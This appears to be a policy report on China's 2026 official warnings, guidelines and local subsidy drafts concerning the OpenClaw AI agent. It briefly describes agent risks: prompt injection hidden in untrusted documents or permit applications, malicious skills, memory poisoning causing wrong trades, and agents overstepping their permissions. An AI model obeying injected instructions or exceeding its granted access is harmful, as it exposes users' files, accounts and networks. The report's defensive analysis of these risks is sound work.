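The right-hand column is inference. CNCERT, the NVDB, the industrial centre and the Public Security centre cited none of these laws in their March warnings about OpenClaw. The industrial centre did refer companies to two sets of industrial rules, one on protecting control systems and one on grading the security of industrial networks. The NVDB mentioned "compliance risks" for offices that keep no record of what the agent does. The Ministry of State Security came nearest to stating a legal duty when it published Xiao Li's case. It reminded new employees of the secrecy laws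 in general and told them never to process secret information with AI tools on the internet or on systems not approved for secrets. That rule covers all AI tools, including chatbots.

The scope of the other duties is debatable. The Data Security Law's approval requirement applies to agencies that commission outsiders to handle government data, and a lawyer could dispute whether a clerk who quietly connects an agent to a model has commissioned anybody. The authorities also decide which systems count as critical infrastructure and do not publish a full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given bank's office computers fall under the regulations. Still, a manager who had to answer for a leak would have good reason not to test these points, and an instruction not to use OpenClaw was the easiest way to avoid testing them.

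### Whether isolation would be enough

The authorities that warned about OpenClaw also told people how to use it. Even the Ministry of State Security, which might have been expected to be the strictest, recommended least privilege and an isolated environment. If these precautions are good enough for a private company, a state office with its own technicians could presumably take them too. CNCERT's alert lends some support to this objection to the restrictions, since CNCERT attributed the trouble so far to "improper installation and use". It described the default settings as "extremely fragile", not "inherently weak" as The Hacker News translates it, and a competent technician can change them.

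No authority seems to have answered the objection directly. The closest was an expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the MIIT, who told state television on 10 March that installing the latest version would fix known flaws but not remove the risk, because the agent could still misread an order or run a malicious skill. The expert urged Party and government bodies, among others, to be cautious. This is a good argument that updates are not enough, but it barely addresses isolation, which the expert also recommended in the form of minimal permissions and human approval for important operations.

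Two of the other warnings go further. The industrial centre described an "inherent" defect in how OpenClaw controls permissions, and the Public Security centre found that every layer of the program had design flaws and that agents overstepped their permissions. If they are right, an office should not rely on limits set inside OpenClaw. But it could still prevent the agent from opening and leaking sensitive files by running OpenClaw on a separate machine that holds none and cannot reach the internal network.

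The more practical argument for exclusion is that IT departments would have to do this work. For offices, the NVDB recommended a separate part of the network, security tests before use and complete logs. A large state bank has hundreds of thousands of employees and cannot inspect every private installation, but it can fairly easily check whether a program is present. No official is on record as making this argument. It justifies stopping employees from installing OpenClaw on their own, but is much weaker against a version that the office sets up and supervises itself.

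Even a well-isolated agent has to receive the files it works on. Cui reports that CNCERT's guide of 22 March also told individual users not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the same advice about bank details. A bank clerk who followed such advice could have the agent summarise a web page safely enough, but could not use it for work on customers' accounts.

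## The case for allowing OpenClaw under safety rules

Most of the official advice from February and March 2026 assumed that people would keep using OpenClaw within limits. Ministries, technical centres and industry bodies explained how to install it, what to keep away from it and when to make it ask for permission. None of them set out a full argument for allowing the program, but their rules imply one. If most of the danger comes from how people set up the agent and what they let it reach, people who confine it can keep using it. Such advice was also practical, because anyone can download open-source software and many people would probably have run OpenClaw whatever the authorities said.

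### The February warning

The MIIT warned about OpenClaw on 5 February, about a month before the craze. According to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which draws on Reuters, the ministry had found people running the program with inadequate security settings. It asked organisations using OpenClaw to check thoroughly whether outsiders could reach it from the public internet, and to strengthen identity checks and access controls. It did not ban the program, so organisations that had already taken these steps could continue using it without changes.

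AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, says the warning came from the ministry's NVDB platform and concerned certain versions of OpenClaw. NTD credits an advisory of the same date to an industrial response team, and this may be the same document.

### The six dos and six don'ts

The NVDB published much fuller guidelines on 11 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). It wrote them with security firms, operators of platforms for reporting software flaws, and companies that provide agents. The agent companies had an obvious interest in advice that let people keep using agents, but they also knew the products well.

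The Chinese text on Huanqiu begins with four settings in which people were using OpenClaw, and gives the main risks and remedies for each.

| Setting | Uses | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Data analysis, documents, administration, finance and knowledge management, through links to the company's existing systems | Malicious add-ons; intrusions that spread across the internal network; leaks or losses from connected databases; compliance problems if nobody can trace the agent's actions | Put the agent on a separate part of the network, away from critical production systems; forbid unapproved OpenClaw terminals on internal networks; test before use; grant minimum permissions; block unnecessary access to other networks, devices and systems; keep full logs |
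| Software development and operations | Writing and running code, inspecting devices, backing up settings, monitoring systems | Unauthorised commands; hijacked devices; attacks on exposed accounts and ports; leaks of passwords, network layouts and interfaces | Avoid live production systems; prefer a virtual machine or sandbox; test before use; grant minimum permissions and never administrator rights; blacklist dangerous commands; require human approval for important operations |
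| Personal assistant | Managing personal information, daily tasks and digital assets, often through a chat app; study and entertainment | Reading, changing or deleting any file; attacks over the internet; prompt injection; theft of keys stored as plain text | Allow access only to necessary folders and never to sensitive ones; prefer encrypted connections; block unnecessary internet access; forbid dangerous commands or ask for a second confirmation; encrypt keys, settings and important personal information |
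| Financial trading | Collecting market data, analysing strategies, placing orders automatically | Wrong trades after someone plants false information in the agent's memory; account takeovers; stolen trading credentials; runaway orders | Isolate the network and grant minimum permissions; close unnecessary ports; add human review and an emergency stop; confirm key operations twice; use official components and patch them; monitor and log the whole process |

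The rule on unapproved terminals appears only among the remedies for offices. It lets each organisation decide whether to approve an installation, and the NVDB did not specify who should decide or on what grounds. A company could therefore refuse every request or approve hundreds and still comply, but it could not let employees connect their own copies of OpenClaw to the internal network without approval.

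The NVDB then gave six pairs of advice for users in general:

1. Download the latest stable version from official channels and switch on update reminders. Back up data before an upgrade, then restart the program and check that the patch has taken effect. Don't use third-party mirror versions or old releases.
2. Check regularly whether the internet can reach the agent, and take it offline at once if so. Don't expose it to the internet. If it needs a connection, use an encrypted channel such as SSH, restrict the addresses that can connect, and require strong passwords, certificates or hardware keys.
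3. Grant only the permissions the task needs, and require confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. Preferably run it in a container or virtual machine. Don't install it from an administrator account.
4. Be careful with skills from ClawHub, and review their code before installing them. Don't use skills that ask the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.
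5. Use browser sandboxes and web filters to block suspicious scripts, and keep logs. If anything looks wrong, disconnect the gateway and reset passwords. Don't visit websites of unknown origin, click unfamiliar links or read untrusted documents.
6. Check for flaws and patch them regularly, and follow security notices from OpenClaw and the NVDB. Security tools and mainstream antivirus software can add real-time protection. Don't switch off detailed logging.

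In the sixth pair, the NVDB lists Party and government organs, alongside companies, public institutions and individuals, as users who can add security tools. This passing mention in a sentence about antivirus software does not authorise any office to install OpenClaw. But the ministry's platform is unlikely to have advised Party offices on protecting the agent if it believed none of them could have it.

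An office could follow both this advice and the warnings to staff that Reuters reported the same day if it ran its own system, as Shenzhen's Futian district did. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes Futian's system, DinTal Claw, as a localised version of OpenClaw and the latest of the "AI digital employees" that the district began introducing in 2025 with DeepSeek's model.

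### Stricter rules for factories

On 12 March the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre issued a warning for industrial companies. These companies were already adopting OpenClaw in design, production and maintenance, according to the text on Huanqiu. The centre referred them to the NVDB's advice and added stricter limits.

The centre told companies that, in principle, they should not give OpenClaw system-level permissions such as control of the operating system, the ability to execute commands, or direct access to key system resources. If a company needed to grant such access, it had to assess and approve the access beforehand, strictly define its scope, and monitor the agent continuously.

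The network rule had no such exception. Companies had to put OpenClaw in an isolated zone and never connect it directly to an industrial control network, which operators use to run machinery. They also could not expose its control pages to the internet. Staff who needed remote access had to use a company VPN or a similar controlled entry point. The centre also wanted add-ons to come only from trusted sources and to carry a verified digital signature, which guards against tampering more reliably than asking a user to read the code.

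These limits would make OpenClaw much less useful. Without command execution, it could still summarise a maintenance manual or draft a report, but it could not do much of the computer work that distinguishes it from a chatbot. The centre seems to have accepted that loss to prevent factory accidents.

### The central bank and the banks' own agents

The central bank gave the finance sector general guidance on AI but did not publish rules for OpenClaw. At its technology conference on 11 March, it called for "active, prudent, safe and orderly" progress in applying AI, as translated in *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026). A bank could cite this wording to justify either starting a pilot project or refusing to start one.

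Two large state-owned banks chose to build agents they could control. In March, Agricultural Bank of China's chairman, Gu Shu, said the bank had launched ABCClaw, which processes data on environmental projects, checks it against other information and drafts due diligence reports for loan officers. Postal Savings Bank of China followed with PSBC-Claw, which it uses internally to monitor information around the clock and warn of risks early. The bank says the system controls which data and skills the agent may use and checks its output. It plans to extend the agent to lending and administration.

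Jiang's headline calls both systems versions of OpenClaw, but PSBC-Claw uses JiuwenClaw, an agent from a separate open-source project. The banks' example therefore supports allowing supervised agents in general more than allowing OpenClaw. It also shows that a bank could forbid employees to install OpenClaw while giving them a similar tool. Lou Feipeng, a researcher at Postal Savings Bank, recommended starting with small pilots in low-risk work and expanding only after they proved effective. Drafting due diligence reports for loans is not obviously low-risk, though a loan officer can check a report before the bank lends money.

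The National Internet Finance Association was more doubtful in its alert of 15 March. According to Du, it warned that OpenClaw's memory files could retain credit records and loan documents for longer than the original business purpose required. It also pointed out that it would be hard to establish who was liable when an agent made a bad trade, because nobody can fully explain how current AI reaches its decisions. Having a person approve each trade might solve that problem, since the person would then have made the decision, but isolating the network or limiting the agent's permissions would not.

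Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported in August that China's central bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified rules and standards for agents that make payments.

### Manuals for the public

On 17 March, the Ministry of State Security published what DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks* describes as the ministry's first "lobster security guidelines". The Chinese title translates as "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on "raising lobsters", slang for running OpenClaw. AI Safety in China reports that the name drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. The advice was mild for a counter-espionage agency. The ministry recommended least privilege and isolation, and told users to encrypt sensitive data and monitor the agent's logs, according to MLex.

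CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association divided their guide of 22 March between four audiences:

- **Ordinary users**, besides isolating OpenClaw and keeping sensitive personal data out of it, should not give it administrator rights and should keep it up to date.
- **Companies** should make sure that people oversee high-risk actions, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026).
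- **Cloud providers** should assess and strengthen the security of the machines they rent out, build in protective tools, and secure their data and the outside software they use.
- **Developers** received technical advice of their own, which Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* mentions without listing.

The advice to cloud providers could do the most good for people with little technical knowledge. A provider that sets up its machines securely protects every customer who uses them, whereas advice to individuals protects only those who follow it.

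On 31 March the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that the draft included measures against "shadow agents", which employees run without approval. These measures turned the NVDB's one-line rule about unapproved terminals into a continuing management task. But the draft excluded commercial systems, and by then many people had moved to packaged products from companies such as Tencent. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) gives 15 April as the end of the public consultation and lists the comments as still under review.

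On April 10, the AIIA, a national alliance of AI companies and research bodies, released guidelines that included a self-inspection procedure for companies, according to GMT8 Press's *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026). The alliance had also begun security tests of cloud providers.

### The trustworthiness trials

Users can follow guidelines for handling an agent, but few can judge whether the agent itself is safe. To help with this, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the MIIT's research institute, announced on 11 March that it would begin testing the trustworthiness of agents like OpenClaw later that month and develop a series of standards (*China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI*, The Star, 2026).

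The only named result comes from the phone maker Xiaomi, which announced in April that its agent, miclaw, was among the first to pass CAICT's "Claw" evaluation for smartphone assistants. TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China’s CAICT mobile* (2026) calls this a regulatory approval, but CAICT does not license products. The article gives no score and does not describe the tests. It is unclear whether this evaluation was part of the trials announced in March.

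CAICT's wider testing in the first quarter of 2026 produced less favorable results. Agents that run on users' devices seldom generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The second finding matters more because agents can carry out such tasks, which can do damage that text alone cannot. AI Safety in China, which reports these results, notes that CAICT has usually published its results without naming the products. Companies that pass can advertise it and those that fail can stay silent, so buyers may not learn which agents to avoid. No result for the original OpenClaw is known.

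### Where the rules conflict

None of the February and March documents created a new legal duty. Even when the authorities wrote "forbid", they were making recommendations. The Star reported on 13 March that China had no regulation aimed specifically at this kind of software or at who is responsible for what an agent does. An employer could still turn the advice into binding workplace rules, and a company that had ignored the advice might struggle after a leak to show that it had met its existing duties to protect data.

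| Issuer | Date | Audience | Strictest rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | 5 February | Organisations using OpenClaw | Check internet exposure and strengthen access controls | None; a warning |
| NVDB | 11 March | Companies, public institutions, Party and government organs, individuals | No unapproved OpenClaw terminals on internal networks | None; recommendations |
| Central bank | 11 March | Financial sector | No specific rule on OpenClaw | None; a policy statement |
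| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | 12 March | Industrial companies | No direct connection to industrial control networks | None of its own, but refers to existing industrial rules |
| National Internet Finance Association | 15 March | Financial institutions and consumers | Caution or avoidance, depending on the account | None; an industry alert |
| Ministry of State Security | 17 March | Users | Least privilege and an isolated environment | None; a user manual |
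| CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association | 22 March | Ordinary users, companies, cloud providers, developers | For ordinary users, no everyday work computers and no sensitive personal data | None; a practice guide |
| TC260 | 31 March | People and organisations deploying open-source agents | Controls on employees' unapproved agents | None; a draft guide |

The documents recommend isolation and narrow permissions, but they differ on personal data. The NVDB describes an assistant that manages its owner's personal information, and recommends encrypting the important parts. CNCERT told ordinary users not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw. Almost any mailbox contains something sensitive, so a person who followed CNCERT's advice strictly could not use the agent to manage email.

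Trading is a less clear case. The NVDB set conditions for automated trading, which implies that it is allowed. Caixin reported that the finance association warned against any use of OpenClaw, which would contradict the NVDB's position. In Du's account, the association only urged caution, which would not.

Some of the NVDB's advice is also hard to reconcile with the work an agent does. In its fifth pair of recommendations, the NVDB tells users not to read untrusted documents. This is a sensible protection against prompt injection, but an agent that sorts email has to read messages from strangers. The user could restrict it to known senders, but that would leave much of the inbox unsorted.

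The advice to install the latest version caused trouble within two weeks, when a major OpenClaw update on 24 March broke many plugins, including the one that connected it to WeChat, according to a headline on DoNews. The NVDB had recommended stable versions and backups, which would have helped users recover. But users still had to choose between updating immediately and risking the loss of functions they relied on, or waiting while known security flaws stayed open.

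### What ordinary users could manage

The rules were hardest to follow for many of the people who were supposed to benefit most from OpenClaw. China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026) praised agents for letting people who cannot code build working applications. But the NVDB told these same people to review a skill's code before installing it.

Even the basic precautions on the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences checklist take technical skill. To find out whether other machines can reach OpenClaw, the user runs a command and looks for port 18789 in the output. If the address beside it is 0.0.0.0, the program is listening on every network connection, and the user has to edit a configuration file to fix this. An experienced programmer can do this in a few minutes, but a retiree who queued outside Tencent's offices to have the program installed probably can't.

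*Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026) quotes Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, as saying that OpenClaw is extremely difficult for ordinary people to configure. Zhou had a commercial reason to say so, since his company was promoting its own "safe lobster". But the same article, from the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that even people with programming skills often found the set-up hard.

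Getting help with OpenClaw is also risky. The finance association warned that criminals were offering to install the program or fix it remotely so they could plant malware or steal financial information. A person who can't set it up safely may also be unable to tell an honest installer from a criminal.

Some users did manage to run OpenClaw with safeguards. Ryan Xie, a Chinese-language teacher in the southern city of Jiangmen, told Bloomberg that he ran it in a container and a sandbox and wrote rules to limit what it did. Companies could also train people before they use it. Yin Tongyue, chairman of the carmaker Chery, said he had asked his staff to wait for a training programme. That is a practical way to apply the NVDB's approval rule, because it delays use without ruling it out.

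OpenClaw's developers later built some of the precautions into the program. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, shows a plugin's source and abilities before installation, according to CBINEWS's *OpenClaw 2.0发布* (2026) ("OpenClaw 2.0 released"). Users can enter passwords and keys in a masked field that keeps them out of the chat and away from the model. A repeated task can run under an earlier approval, but the agent must ask again if the task changes. One command now checks for network exposure and excessive permissions, replacing part of the manual inspection that the university's checklist required.

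Zhou had meanwhile become more pessimistic. In June he said that the uncertainty created by an agent's ability to evolve would become an unsolvable security problem for companies' internal networks, according to Beijing News' *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026) ("Zhou Hongyi gives up the 'safe lobster' to make a Chinese Mythos"). By then he was promoting a rival to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software flaws. "Unsolvable" is too strong for an agent with no access to anything important, but his objection exposes a weakness in the NVDB's advice to test an agent before deployment, because the agent may later acquire abilities that nobody tested. Version 2.0 made this more likely by letting OpenClaw automatically turn methods from completed tasks into new skills. A company that approved the agent in September would have to keep checking any skills the agent had added since.

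## The case for subsidising OpenClaw

While the security authorities were explaining how to confine OpenClaw, several local governments were offering money to people who would build on it. Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is based, published draft subsidies on 7 March 2026. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a manufacturing city in Jiangsu province, followed on 9 March, and at least four more districts and cities joined them within about a week. OpenClaw is free, so most of the money was for other things a business needs, such as computing power, data, offices and housing for the founder.

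### One founder instead of a team

The promoters' argument starts with the one-person company, which Chinese policy papers abbreviate as OPC. Xinhua's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* ("Several places announce that they are 'raising lobsters'"), a round-up of the local drafts, defines it as a business in which one person uses AI to handle everything from research and production to operations and marketing. The founder gives agents the jobs that once required hiring a programmer, a bookkeeper and someone to answer customers. Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that this use of agents drew the districts to OpenClaw.

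Shenzhen officials had adopted the idea of one-person AI companies before the OpenClaw craze. Their city-wide plan took effect on 1 January 2026 and set a target of more than ten "OPC communities" by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Longgang wrote its draft to carry out that plan, and with OpenClaw the district had a free tool that people had already heard of.

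Officials also count small teams as "one-person" businesses. Guangzhou's Haizhu district later supported such businesses with up to ten people. Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, offers subsidised rental housing to at most three people in each OPC team, and to no more than half of the team's insured employees. A team therefore needs at least six insured employees to fill all three places.

One-person AI companies have trouble borrowing. Dong Xiaoyu, of the state-owned Zhongguancun Development Group, explains in Securities Daily's *增量政策力挺人工智能一人公司* (2026) ("New policies back AI one-person companies") that they have high development costs, unstable early revenue and none of the usual collateral. A bank can lend against a factory's machines, but a laptop and a language model subscription are worth little as security. Public money can therefore keep a sound business running until it has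 customers, but it can also prop up unsound businesses.

Districts also wanted the founders themselves. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) describes the aim as attracting AI developers and solo entrepreneurs from around the world. A founder who works alone on a computer can move to another city in a week, so a district may attract one with a desk and a few months' rent, far less than it would spend to attract a factory. The founder can leave just as easily when the free rent ends.

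Longgang and Wuxi both presented their drafts as part of AI Plus, the national programme that sets adoption targets for AI agents. In *China's OpenClaw push* (2026), Cheng, an analyst at the consultancy Sinolytics, argues that local governments used to compete on the companies and jobs they attracted, and now compete on the number of agents running and the computing power these consume. The subsidies fit this description, since many of them cover computing or the cost of installing agents. They may also help districts that have invested in data centres. Wuxi's computing subsidy, for example, applies only to platforms inside the zone, so the money would pay for the use of local machines.

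### Wuxi's twelve measures

The Wuxi zone's draft combined grants for technology with help for founders and a few conditions on security. Xinhua's summary of it contains twelve items:

1. **Cloud platforms.** Local platforms that set up an "OpenClaw service zone", with free installation and development toolkits, can recover their full costs up to 1 million yuan (about $145,000).
2. **Computing.** Organisations that use the zone's computing platforms for research and development can receive up to 300,000 yuan a year.
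3. **Data.** The zone contributes up to 500,000 yuan towards data labelling, in which people mark up examples for training AI, and up to 100,000 yuan towards buying data.
4. **Industrial models.** A company that develops a specialised model for tasks such as factory inspection or predicting when machines will need repair receives 500,000 yuan once the model passes national registration.
5. **Robotics and inspection.** Projects that use OpenClaw or other open-source tools to achieve key technologies in robots or automated inspection can receive up to 5 million yuan.
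6. **Laboratories.** Leading manufacturers that run open-source laboratories or set open-source standards can receive up to 1 million yuan.
7. **Demonstration projects.** The zone selects model applications each year and refunds 20% of what the company spent on the relevant technology and products, up to 2 million yuan.
8. **Offices for start-ups.** New projects can have up to three years without rent.
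9. **Offices for growing companies.** Fast-growing companies can have their rent subsidised for up to five years, on up to 3,000 square metres a year.
10. **Contributors.** Outstanding contributors to the OpenClaw community who start their first business in the zone can receive up to 120,000 yuan for living costs.
11. **Security standards.** Anyone deploying OpenClaw must obtain certification that it is compatible with domestic technology, which the zone presents as a way to reduce supply-chain risk.
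12. **Overseas business and security.** Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw must enforce least privilege, block access to sensitive data directories and hold regular exercises in which testers attack the system. The zone would also explore setting up a centre to advise companies on sending data abroad and protecting intellectual property.

Much of this money does not depend on OpenClaw. Xinhua's summary presents the data support as a way to feed the "lobster", but it does not link the computing or office support to OpenClaw, and the industrial models may use any open-source tools. Cang (2026), in *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*, describes the reward for industrial models as a reward for work done with OpenClaw, which makes the draft seem more focused on OpenClaw than it was. A company making inspection cameras could probably have claimed several of the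 grants without installing an agent.

The security terms were worded more strictly than the national advice, using "must" where the national bodies only recommended. The zone published them a day before CNCERT's alert and two days before the NVDB's guidelines. The terms were sensibly aimed at cloud platforms. A provider could, for instance, run every customer's agent from an account that cannot open the folder containing the company's payroll.

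But somebody would have had to decide which directories were sensitive, and Xinhua's summary mentions neither inspections nor penalties. A platform that could lose its subsidy for breaking the rules would have had a reason to follow them, but one that never applied for a subsidy might not. The rule on directories also did not protect a founder who ran the original program on a laptop, although the certification requirement seems to have covered any installation.

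### Longgang and the other districts

The Longgang district government's draft, known as the "Lobster Ten", was more closely tied to OpenClaw. Officially titled *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* ("Measures to support OpenClaw and OPC development, draft for comment"), it begins with free installation at "lobster service zones". Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code to international projects, publishing skills for the district's main industries, or connecting OpenClaw to robots. Companies could get half off data services and 30% off a "lobster box", a storage device that comes ready to run OpenClaw.

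The main subsidy for ordinary businesses was a voucher for "digital employees". It covered up to 40% of the cost of buying or building an OpenClaw system, capped at 2 million yuan per company per year. Founders of one-person companies could get up to two months' free lodging, three months' free computing in an approved community, and reduced office rent for up to 18 months.

News reports often gave Longgang's top figure as 10 million yuan. Reuters described subsidies and financing up to that amount for companies that built notable OpenClaw applications. In the draft, 10 million yuan is the most that government-backed funds would invest in a one-person company (OPC) at its earliest stage, in exchange for shares. The funds could recover their money or make a profit if the company succeeded. The draft's largest grants were 4 million yuan, for industry-leading demonstration projects and for the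 operators of OPC communities.

Unlike Wuxi's security terms, Longgang's draft sets no conditions on how subsidised companies run the agent, so a company could have received 2 million yuan for giving OpenClaw access to all its files. The draft does promise to remove personal details from the public data it offers founders on transport, medicine and city management.

The other places offered similar support in different proportions. Nanjing's Qixia district concentrated on running costs, according to GMT8 Press's *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026). Cheng, the only source to include Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district, describes the packages in all six places as nearly identical.

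| Place | Draft published | Support for using or installing OpenClaw | Support for founders | Largest amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 40% of project costs, up to 2 million yuan a year | Two months' lodging; reduced office rent for up to 18 months | Grants of 4 million yuan; separately, 10 million in equity | Longgang government |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 20% of purchases for selected projects, up to 2 million yuan | Up to three years without rent; up to 120,000 yuan for living costs | 5 million yuan | Xinhua |
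| Changshu | By 11 March | 30% of project costs for manufacturing, up to 1 million yuan a year | 30 days' free office, lodging and meals; help with housing | 6 million yuan for founders chosen for official talent schemes | Xinhua |
| Hefei high-tech zone | By 11 March | Computing vouchers and data | Equity investment and access to places to test products | 10 million yuan | Xinhua, Cheng |
| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | Soon after the first four | Free installation and computing subsidies | OPC community programmes | No separate figure reported | Cheng |
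| Qixia, Nanjing | By 11 March | Free installation and toolkits | Free computing and subsidised fees for Chinese models in an OPC community | No separate figure reported | GMT8 Press |

Changshu's thirteen measures show how much some places would offer to attract people rather than software. The city is within commuting distance of Shanghai, and it offered to subsidise founders' high-speed rail tickets. It also offered up to 2 million yuan towards buying a home, twice the annual limit on its OpenClaw subsidy for a manufacturing company. Another measure, more useful for security, proposed a certification service for developers of OpenClaw skills.

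Beyond the six places, Longhua, another Shenzhen district, offered key projects up to 20 million yuan in a 10 March draft policy for AI agents in general, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). Shanghai also held a competition for developers, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026).

### What a company would receive

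Each of the main subsidies for using OpenClaw pays a percentage of a company's spending, up to a cap. Wuxi pays 20% up to 2 million yuan, so its subsidy stops growing once a company has spent 10 million. Longgang pays 40% up to the same cap, which a company reaches after spending 5 million. Changshu pays 30% up to 1 million yuan, which a company reaches after spending about 3.3 million.

| Company's spending | Longgang pays at most | Wuxi pays at most | Changshu pays at most |
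|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million yuan | 400,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 million yuan | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 million yuan | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| 20 million yuan | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million |

A manufacturer planning to spend 5 million yuan could therefore get twice as much from Longgang as from Wuxi, although Longgang promised "not more than" 40% and could have paid less. Longgang's subsidy was also easier to get, since Wuxi would pay only for projects it had selected as demonstrations. Wuxi counted only purchases as spending, while Longgang counted the total cost of the project, even if the company built the system itself.

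Longgang might have paid the manufacturer even more. Its draft had a separate award for OpenClaw demonstration projects, worth 30% of their cost up to 1 million yuan. If the company could claim both, a selected project costing 5 million yuan could have received 3 million from the district, or 60% of its cost. A sentence at the end of the draft limits each recipient to the higher of overlapping awards, but it comes after the list of competition prizes, and it is unclear whether it applies to the whole document.

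These sums have little relevance to one-person companies. A founder who spends 50,000 yuan on an OpenClaw system would get at most 20,000 back in Longgang, and 10,000 in Wuxi if the zone chose the project. Three years of free rent would probably be worth much more. The drafts used one program to support two quite different groups: established companies that wanted to automate their work and individuals just starting out.

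### Agents in government offices

Shenzhen's Futian district launched its agent for civil servants, informally called the "Government Lobster", on the same weekend that Longgang published its draft. China Daily describes two uses:

- **Health permits.** When a business applies to change its health permit, the agent downloads seven types of documents, reviews them and gives staff an opinion within minutes. Staff previously did this preliminary check themselves, and it could take a full working day.
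- **Public comments.** The district's staff used to spend up to a month sorting requests from the public, analysing them and looking for causes. The agent can do this after a single command, and can also compare the district's practices with those of other large cities and suggest improvements.

Li Xiaoming, a Futian data management official, said the main purpose was to relieve front-line staff of long, tedious tasks so they could provide better service. This is the same argument made for one-person companies, that the agent can do the routine work while a person makes the judgements. In the permit example, the agent only gives an opinion for staff to consult.

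The time savings are plausible for this kind of paperwork, but only the district and its supplier have described them. Neither has said how often the agent overlooks a missing document, or how long staff spend checking its opinions. Xiao Yanghua, a professor at Fudan University, has an obvious interest in promoting the supplier, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, because he is its chief scientist. He said that government departments around the country wanted the company's digital employees and that many would probably adopt them.

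Xiao also said that the agent ran on the government's external network, which carries non-secret work and is separate from the network for secret documents, and that it relied on the existing cloud security there. This addresses some of the security concerns about OpenClaw, since the district installs the program, chooses what it can reach and can keep records of its actions. Prompt injection remains a risk because strangers write the permit applications and public comments, and an applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document. Neither Xiao nor the district has explained what would happen if the agent followed such an instruction.

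The city's health sector was interested too. Thousands of people attended the OpenClaw training session held under Shenzhen's health commission, but their attendance doesn't show whether any hospital or office went on to use the program.

### What became of the drafts

Longgang, Wuxi, Changshu, Hefei, Xiaoshan and Qixia all drafted OpenClaw measures, but no final version of any of them is known, and no one has reported a payment under them. Longgang's draft set a three-year term but left the start date blank. The districts may have adopted some of the drafts without attracting attention, but Longgang's later actions suggest that it moved much of the content into broader programmes.

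At a conference on AI and robots on 30 May, the district released revised measures for the whole AI industry. The Paper's *“All in AI”再升级！中国工业第一区，深圳龙岗剑指“AI强区”* (2026) ("'All in AI' upgraded") reports that Longgang raised its annual support from 60 million to 160 million yuan and added a special fund of 100 million yuan. The article mentions OpenClaw only as a sign that agents had become a reality. The district had already drafted the revision in February, so it was not a rewrite of the Lobster Ten. That draft, the Longgang government's *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施（修订稿）* ("Measures to support the AI industry, revised draft"), offered companies up to 20 million yuan for computing alone, ten times the annual limit on the OpenClaw voucher.

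Parts of the March package reappeared separately in June, when the district advertised a free seven-day training course with 40 places for founders of one-person companies. Those who then started a business in Longgang would get two months' free lodging, as the Lobster Ten had proposed, and 5,000 yuan in vouchers for making hardware prototypes. But Luo (2026), in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训* ("Longgang launches free OPC training"), reports that students would build their agents on Coze, a ByteDance platform, rather than with OpenClaw.

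In September Longgang began offering every company in the district its own agent, which has information on government policies and helps the company deal with officials. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (2026) ("Longgang builds AI into its services for business"), the district also gave away 100 billion tokens. Each company could receive up to 1 billion, worth about 10,000 yuan. If 100 companies claimed the maximum, they would use up the whole supply, worth about 1 million yuan. Longgang has some 30,000 industrial companies, and an equal split among them would give each about 33 yuan's worth.

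The clearest record of spending concerns robots. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that by early September, Longgang had paid more than 10 million yuan through vouchers that help factories buy them. Neither that article nor the newspaper's 15 October report on the district's new status as a provincial test zone for AI and robots mentions OpenClaw. The October report says Longgang wants more than 90% adoption of AI agents and intelligent terminals by 2028, two years before the national deadline for the same level.

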